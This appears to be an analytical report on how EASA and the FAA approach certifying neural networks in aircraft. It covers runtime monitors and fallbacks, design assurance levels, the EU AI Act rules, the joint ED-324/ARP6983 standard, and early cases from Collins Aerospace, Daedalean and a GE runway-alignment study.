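Switching a component off is safe only if the aircraft can do without it. For the Smart Eye, Forsberg and colleagues classed the loss of guidance as follows:

| When the guidance disappears | Failure class |
|---|---|
| At the height where the pilot decides whether to continue the landing | Minor |
| Below that height | Major |
| Less than 100 feet above the touchdown zone | Hazardous |

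In each case the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away, which is more dangerous closer to the ground. Showing false guidance is catastrophic, so the monitor has to avoid both false alarms and missed errors.

An airliner takes about 8 seconds to descend the last 100 feet. If the monitor checks ten times a second and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of a false alarm per landing is about 80 in a million. With a landing every two hours, that is 4 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, or 400 times the limit for a hazardous failure condition. Requiring two alarms in a row would help, but glare may cause both, and the second check adds a delay.

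A monitor that is too sensitive can also make the aircraft less safe, because false alarms trigger the fallback more often and the fallback can itself fail. Suppose the recovery function fails once in 10,000 uses. If only real errors trigger it, once every 1,000 hours, it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If false alarms trigger it every 10 hours, the rate rises to 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the rate of undetected errors with an independent monitor.

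The best response is a fallback that can complete the task. Forsberg and colleagues assume a second complete vision system on standby, because a single one could not meet the limit for the last 100 feet. But if the standby uses an identical network, it may fail in the same fog.

Better monitors would also help. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) considers limited monitor performance a major bottleneck in autonomous vehicles. Designers normally forbid a monitor to use the network's output, but the paper derives conditions under which it can do so without losing the safety guarantee. As a hypothetical example, a network might suggest an escape route that the monitor then checks with simple geometry. A bad suggestion would waste time, but it could not make an unsafe route pass the check.

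The most common fallback today is the crew. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that current safety assurance relies on handing control from automation to a human. ASTM also allows a human to serve as the recovery function. Relying on the crew is reasonable for a cruise altitude recommendation, which a pilot can ignore, but much less reasonable when touchdown is seconds away or fewer pilots are on board.

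### Whether a monitor lowers the network's assurance level

In conventional systems, if a catastrophic failure requires two independent parts to fail, ARP4754B generally lets developers assign level A to one and at least level C to the other, or level B to both. A drone's neural network might therefore need only level C if its terrain monitor and recovery autopilot have level A. ASTM goes further, since the complex function it covers may have had no design assurance.

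EASA is stricter. Its 2024 concept paper states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". A constituent is a group of hardware and software that contains a trained model and the conventional programs that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. On Bezzecchi and colleagues' broad reading of this statement, a network in a level A function would itself need level A assurance even with a monitor, and EASA does not yet accept networks at that level.

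The rule can also be read more narrowly, as forbidding reductions only within a constituent. Safety engineers might then assign level C to the whole constituent because a level A monitor outside it prevents the catastrophic outcome, and every item inside would have to meet level C. On this reading, designers should keep the monitor and fallback outside the constituent, with their own sensors and computer where possible. The runway sign reader, with two level D networks in a level C system, would still fail the rule if both networks belonged to one constituent. An applicant would have to settle the interpretation with EASA before choosing the architecture.

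The FAA also gave no relief when Collins Aerospace applied for its cruise altitude network, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. This is weak evidence about monitored networks in critical functions, because the function was already at level D and the only lower level has no objectives.

EASA's caution makes sense where a monitor shares a camera or training data with the network, because a small common weakness can cancel most of the benefit. It is harder to justify for the terrain monitor, which engineers can prove correct whatever the network does. EASA intends to revisit the restriction as experience grows. Until then, a monitor can still help applicants address the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain a network. EASA expects them to address that risk separately, and the network still needs the evidence required at its own level.

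## How EASA and the FAA accept neural networks, and the first cases

EASA and the FAA both intend to approve neural networks in aircraft. EASA started with general guidance and is turning it into rules, while the FAA agrees on the evidence needed for one product at a time and expects broader standards to follow. The best-documented result so far is an agreement between the FAA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace about one small network at level D.

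### EASA's roadmap and its levels of AI

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and the current one in May 2023. The first phase produced two concept papers, in 2021 and 2024, which set out the evidence EASA expects from applicants. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the second phase to 2024–2027. In this phase, EASA is writing rules, extending its guidance to more kinds of AI and deciding how to treat AI tools.

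The roadmap sorts AI by how it shares work with people, as EASA (2026) explained to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

| AI level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting recorded flight data for later study |
| 1 | Helps a person to take in information or decide | Recommending a cruising altitude |
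| 2 | Decides or acts by itself while a person oversees it | Steering along the runway while a pilot can take over |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Steering along the runway with no pilot |

The AI level depends on what people do and is separate from the design assurance level, which depends on what happens if the function fails. A vision system that shows a pilot the runway in fog has AI level 1 because it only assists. But false guidance just before touchdown could be catastrophic, in which case the function would need design assurance level A. A network that adjusts the cabin temperature unsupervised might have AI level 3 and need only design assurance level D or E.

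Issue 2 of the concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI levels 1 and 2. Besides learning assurance, it requires explanations that suit the pilot. For example, the system might show the wind forecast it used to recommend an altitude, so that the pilot can judge whether the recommendation makes sense. Applicants must also record data for monitoring and accident investigation, and assess ethical questions such as whether pilots will lose skills by relying on the system.

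EASA set two limits for its first approvals. It accepts only networks trained offline with supervised learning, and no AI constituent may contain items at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the second limit to the lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance techniques.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and AI level 3. The guidance on AI level 3 will be of limited use for flight controls if the ban on levels A and B remains, because a function that flies an aircraft with nobody in charge will usually have hazardous or catastrophic failure conditions.

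A concept paper is not binding, but EASA can apply it to a project through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a design feature that the existing rules did not foresee. EASA can also raise a certification review item, a document in which EASA and the applicant settle an open question. EASA was already applying the concept papers this way when it published the 2023 roadmap.

### From the EU AI Act to aviation rules

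The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI in many industries. These include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation safety regulation so that future aviation rules on AI must take these requirements into account. Avionics makers will therefore meet most of the Act's requirements through EASA's rules.

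EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four tasks. The first two cover a general framework and its means of compliance. The third adapts the rules for the fields named in Article 108, and the fourth does the same for other fields, such as aerodromes. The list of rules to amend has 17 entries, from aircraft design and maintenance to air traffic control and pilot licensing.

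The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for AI levels 1 and 2. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, it includes both supervised and unsupervised learning, so its technical scope is wider than that of EASA's first approvals. The group that helped write it included Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the FAA. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the training company CAE's regulatory team describes the proposal as a set of high-level, technology-neutral requirements that do not amend the rules for each sector.

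The second proposal is therefore at least as important for manufacturers. If the first requires a network's training data to represent the conditions of service, the second must define how that requirement fits into the approval of an aircraft design, who checks it, and what happens when an airline changes how it uses the aircraft.

The consultation on EASA's first proposal was set at three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), and comments closed in March 2026. EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had yet to publish either its responses to the comments or the second proposal. There appears to be no public sign of either since, so EASA will probably miss its 2026 target for the second proposal.

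The law behind the proposals has also changed. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to simpler AI rules (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). An earlier draft amended both the AI Act and the basic aviation regulation (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). EASA may have to adjust its proposals to match.

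Engineers also use AI on the ground, to write tests or to work through certification requirements. EASA suggests that such a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but that it needs qualification to match the risk if people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check. An AI program that proposes test cases for an engineer to review may therefore need no qualification, while one that decides whether the aircraft software has passed would need it.

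### The FAA's roadmap and issue papers

The FAA began examining machine learning in 2021 or 2022 and held a series of technical meetings with industry before publishing its roadmap in 2024. It wants applicants to use existing safety processes where they are adequate. It is starting with frozen models and narrow functions of low criticality, and considers experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights good places to gain experience. In the roadmap, the FAA also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and develop the system.

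When existing methods do not fit a project, the FAA uses an issue paper, which records the certification question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the solution they agree on. EASA's certification review item is similar. Issue papers let the FAA accept new evidence for a neural network without first writing a general rule, but each agreement applies only to its own project, so the FAA need not accept the same evidence from another applicant.

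The FAA described six characteristics of a trained model at its meetings with industry. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and to show that the installed system meets them. The requirements on the right are invented examples for a network that recommends cruising altitudes.

| Characteristic | What it measures | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the development data | Within 500 feet of the original algorithm in 99 per cent of cases |
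| Behaviour | Output inside and outside the operational design domain | No recommendation if the aircraft's weight is outside the approved range |
| Expected error | Statistical estimate of the error in use | Average error below 200 feet |
| Level of confidence | Statistical certainty about the quality of the output | 95 per cent confidence in that average |
| Sensitivity | Change in output for a small change in input | At most 300 feet for one degree of air temperature |
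| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Data for every combination of weight and temperature bands |

These are measurable properties of the finished network, so they are easier to check than a developer's account of the training. But the FAA defines behaviour oddly, counting every output as intended if the input lies inside the operational design domain and as unintended if it lies outside. If a runway network mistakes a road for the runway on a clear day, the input is inside the domain, so the mistake counts as an error in intended behaviour, although the network was never required to find roads. The measured error rate would reveal a frequent mistake of this kind but probably not a rare one.

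### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

EASA and the FAA both take part in the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee writing ED-324, called ARP6983 in the United States. The document is meant to be a single method that both authorities accept for machine learning, as DO-178C is for software.

The standard adds a layer between system engineering and software and hardware engineering. System engineers follow ARP4754B as before and assign a function to a machine learning constituent, which contains the model and the processing of its inputs and outputs. Developers then write requirements for the constituent, prepare the data, train the model and verify it. Software and hardware engineers implement the result under DO-178C and DO-254, which stay the same.

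Under those two standards, programmers can show that the code follows the model's description, but not that the installed network is as accurate as the trained one. The committee therefore wants developers to compare the two after integrating the network into the system or its software.

The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Its target date has moved from June 2026 to the end of December. At a EUROCAE event in April, a panel from Airbus, Thales, Collins Aerospace, EASA and the engineering firm Anzen discussed it as the coming "first AI Standard". EUROCAE (2026) reports that the panellists thought the standard could accommodate AI while maintaining aviation's level of safety, but called for more work on standards.

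Neither EASA nor the FAA had promised to accept the standard when Bezzecchi and colleagues described it in 2025. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late to support the rules the agency has to write under the AI Act, and the delay to December makes that more likely. EASA also wanted the standard to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to draw on broad industry experience.

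The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft standard puts too much weight on how developers work and too little on the finished network. The FAA accepts DO-178C, which is also largely about development work, but good development records are weaker evidence for a neural network because two networks with matching records can still behave differently. The draft standard does require developers to verify the trained model, so the disagreement is about emphasis.

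### Collins Aerospace's cruise altitude network

The most advanced case in the United States is Recommended Cruise Level, a neural network from Collins Aerospace that advises pilots on cruise altitude. Collins chose this function because it is at level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the company and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

Collins began with a white paper that described three things:

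1. the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
2. the data, how the company had collected and prepared them, and the training process with its tools and settings;
3. test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the requirements of the advisory function.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper that records the method. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment, so Collins can use the method for more than one product.

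Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, conclude that the project shows machine learning "can be certified under existing processes". This slightly overstates the result, because an approved issue paper settles what the applicant has to show, and the equipment still needs its own approval. Their September 2025 account reports the agreement but no approved equipment, and it is unclear whether any has been approved since. They also give no accuracy limits or data set sizes, so another company could provide the same kinds of evidence but would not know how much was enough.

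The function was also a good choice because the algorithm that the network replaces can supply the correct answer for any test input, a reference that a company with a camera system doesn't have.

### Daedalean and the approvals expected in Europe

Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on learning assurance, took on that harder task. Its first product is a camera system that warns the single pilot of a small aircraft about other traffic. The system's neural network searches the image for possible hazards, from birds to helicopters. A second system guides the pilot to the runway. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that Daedalean worked with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne to offer both systems for existing light aircraft and helicopters.

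According to an old roadmap on its website, Daedalean applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft type, for traffic detection. In April 2022, the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued a certification review item. The company expected approval of both systems at level C in 2023 and wanted to follow them in 2024 with a level B emergency system that would land the aircraft by itself.

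None of these dates was met. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025 as the expected date for traffic detection. The emergency landing system also conflicts with EASA's 2024 concept paper, which excludes items at level B.

EASA's expectations also slipped. In October 2024, its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework made a first certification at AI level 1 possible in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first approvals by the end of that year. According to Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, the likely first candidate was a system that warns pilots when they might run off the end of the runway, followed by traffic detection.

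No public source appears to confirm that any of these approvals has been granted. EASA has certified a runway-overrun warning for the Embraer E-Jet E2, according to AeroTime's *EASA certifies runway overrun alert technology for Embraer E-Jet E2*. But such a system can calculate stopping distance from speed, weight and runway condition without machine learning, so its certification is not evidence that EASA has approved a neural network. An approval for minor equipment could go unnoticed, but EASA and its applicants had announced this milestone for years and would have had good reason to publicise it.

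### From level D to levels A and B

If the FAA approves equipment with the cruise altitude network, the approval would show that an authority can accept data, training records and statistical tests as evidence for airborne software, and that using a neural network is not an obstacle in itself. Engineers on both sides would also learn which documents are useful and where their definitions differ.

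Approval at level D would not show how to meet the requirements that make levels A and B difficult. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, source code or structural coverage, so a developer can meet it without solving the problems that neural networks cause in those areas.

Service experience would help only with the next step up, to level C. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year with the network, would need one year to log the 300,000 failure-free hours required for level C, 100 years to log enough for level B, and 10,000 years for level A.

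Even this assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the network recommends an altitude 2,000 feet too low, the aircraft burns some extra fuel, and the crew may never know. Experience with one network is also of little use in judging another, so a million hours of good altitude advice are no evidence that a camera system will find a runway in snow.

Level C is a more informative test because the objectives for low-level requirements and code coverage start there, and an applicant has to convince the authority that other evidence serves the same purpose. If EASA or the FAA approved Daedalean's traffic detection at that level, the arguments it accepted would also be relevant to higher levels, although the gap between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ would remain.

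### The Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a different basis for approval that might work at every level. Instead of meeting the objectives of DO-178C one by one, an applicant would argue that the product has three Overarching Properties, which Michael Holloway of NASA defined in 2019:

- **Intent:** the intended behaviour, as the developers have defined it, is correct and complete compared with what people want from the product.
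- **Correctness:** the product does what that definition requires in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The intended behaviour of the two-neuron network that compares airspeeds is to output the distance between the readings. Intent holds if a warning based on that distance is what the crew needs. Correctness holds if the installed network calculates the distance accurately enough for every possible pair of readings. Innocuity would fail if the program around the network contained a forgotten test mode that switched the warning off.

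The approach suits new technology because the applicant may use any evidence that supports the argument. It also addresses a weakness of DO-178C, which often doesn't explain why meeting an objective is enough. But a reviewer has more to judge in an argument than in a list of objectives, and two reviewers may disagree about whether the argument is convincing.

### GE's runway-alignment study

In work for the FAA, a team led by GE Aerospace applied the Overarching Properties to a neural network, first with a level D function and then with one it assumed to be level A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) presents the second case. The system is hypothetical, and the research does not represent FAA policy.

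After touchdown, the system keeps the aircraft on the centre line of the runway:

1. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, photograph the runway.
2. Conventional software prepares each image for its network.
3. A filter rejects images unlike those in the training data.
4. A neural network for each camera estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing.
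5. The flight management system compares the three estimates and sends a steering command to the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues considered one version in which a pilot can take over and another without a pilot. In both, they classed loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic.

Other researchers had already trained the network on 179,327 flight simulator images of a small Cessna on one runway at different times of day. They had shrunk every image to 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep the network simple enough for formal verification. The table gives the mean squared error for two versions, with the errors in position and angle combined.

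| Test images | Trained on morning images only | Trained on all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Night | 103.4 | 15.7 |

The study uses the second version, whose error at night is four to six times as large as in the other conditions. If position is in metres and the error is the sum of both squared errors, a value of 15.7 corresponds to a typical sideways error of up to 4 metres.

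For Intent, the team requires correct and complete requirements and training data that match the foreseeable operating conditions. For Correctness, developers must verify both the trained network and the installed version on data not used in training. Innocuity was the hardest property, because nobody can show that a given part of a network serves no requirement. The team therefore has safety engineers list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, including an ordinary wrong answer to an ordinary image. A requirement on either the network or the equipment that receives its output must address each one.

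If the list is complete and every requirement works, nothing harmful remains, whatever happens inside the network. This is a sensible way to avoid explaining individual weights, but it depends entirely on the list being complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove for a real-world system. Their own list is only an example, with two failure conditions for the network: small distortions of the image, and inputs unlike the training data.

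The example requirements also still need much work. The main one requires the network to output the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but not the sideways distance, and it sets no limit on the error. The requirements are therefore incomplete, so Intent would fail by the study's own definition. Another requires the training data to include all known variations that could affect the output, but a developer could meet it and still get a network that steers badly at night.

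The protection against wrong answers is a requirement to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This has several gaps:

- If darkness misleads all three networks in the same way, their estimates agree and there is no announcement. The study apparently uses the same trained network three times, so this is a serious possibility.
- If two networks make the same mistake, the requirement does not apply, and the correct third estimate may be outvoted.
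- At 60 knots, an aircraft that points 2 degrees off course moves about a metre sideways every second. With ten cycles per second, the delay costs a metre, but with one cycle per second, the rate at which the researchers collected their images, it costs 11.
- An announcement does not steer the aircraft. Without a pilot or another guidance system, detecting the wrong steering only replaces one catastrophic failure condition with another, the loss of steering.

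Paul and colleagues present the three networks as a simple illustration, so these gaps do not refute the method. A real applicant could add a fallback and a different kind of sensor, such as satellite navigation. But the study offers only a structure for an argument at level A, with almost none of the evidence. The team leaves open how to define an abnormal image, measure a network's failure probability, test whether data are representative and detect failures in operation. The same problems stand in the way of approval under DO-178C.

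### Comparing the two routes

| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | General guidance, then rules and approvals | Individual projects, then general standards |
| Main documents | Concept papers and NPA 2025-07 | 2024 roadmap and issue papers |
| First uses | AI levels 1 and 2, with no items at level A or B | Narrow functions of low criticality, such as advice at level D |
| Emphasis | The whole development process, human factors and ethics | Measured characteristics of the installed model |

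Because EASA publishes guidance first, any company can read it before designing a product. Applicants also have to consider the pilot and the data early, when changes are still easy to make. The risk is that EASA writes requirements that nobody can meet or that turn out not to matter. For example, it demands a bound on the generalisation gap, but the bounds for large networks are too wide to be useful.

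The FAA learns from a real product before it sets general standards, so it is less likely to require something impossible. But a single advisory function is a narrow basis for those standards, and outsiders can learn little from an agreement whose details are not public. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both authorities publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI. They also warn that two separate approvals could make the technology too expensive to use. All three work for manufacturers that would have to pay for both approvals, but the concern is reasonable for a function that saves only a little fuel.

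In practice the two routes overlap. EASA handles early projects case by case through special conditions, and the FAA belongs to the group that helped write EASA's proposal. A manufacturer could use one independent test set to estimate the expected error for the FAA and to support its claims about generalisation for EASA. It would still need to complete EASA's ethics assessment and meet the FAA's sensitivity requirements, each in the form the authority wants.

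A safety agreement between the United States and the EU already lets the FAA and EASA rely on each other's findings for conventional equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues want them to extend this to AI and to assess some early projects together. At their 2026 conference, the two agencies agreed to work on common approval methods for new technologies, according to AVweb's *FAA EASA to streamline advanced aviation* (2026). A joint review of a level C camera system would be a good test because it would force them to agree on how much evidence is enough.
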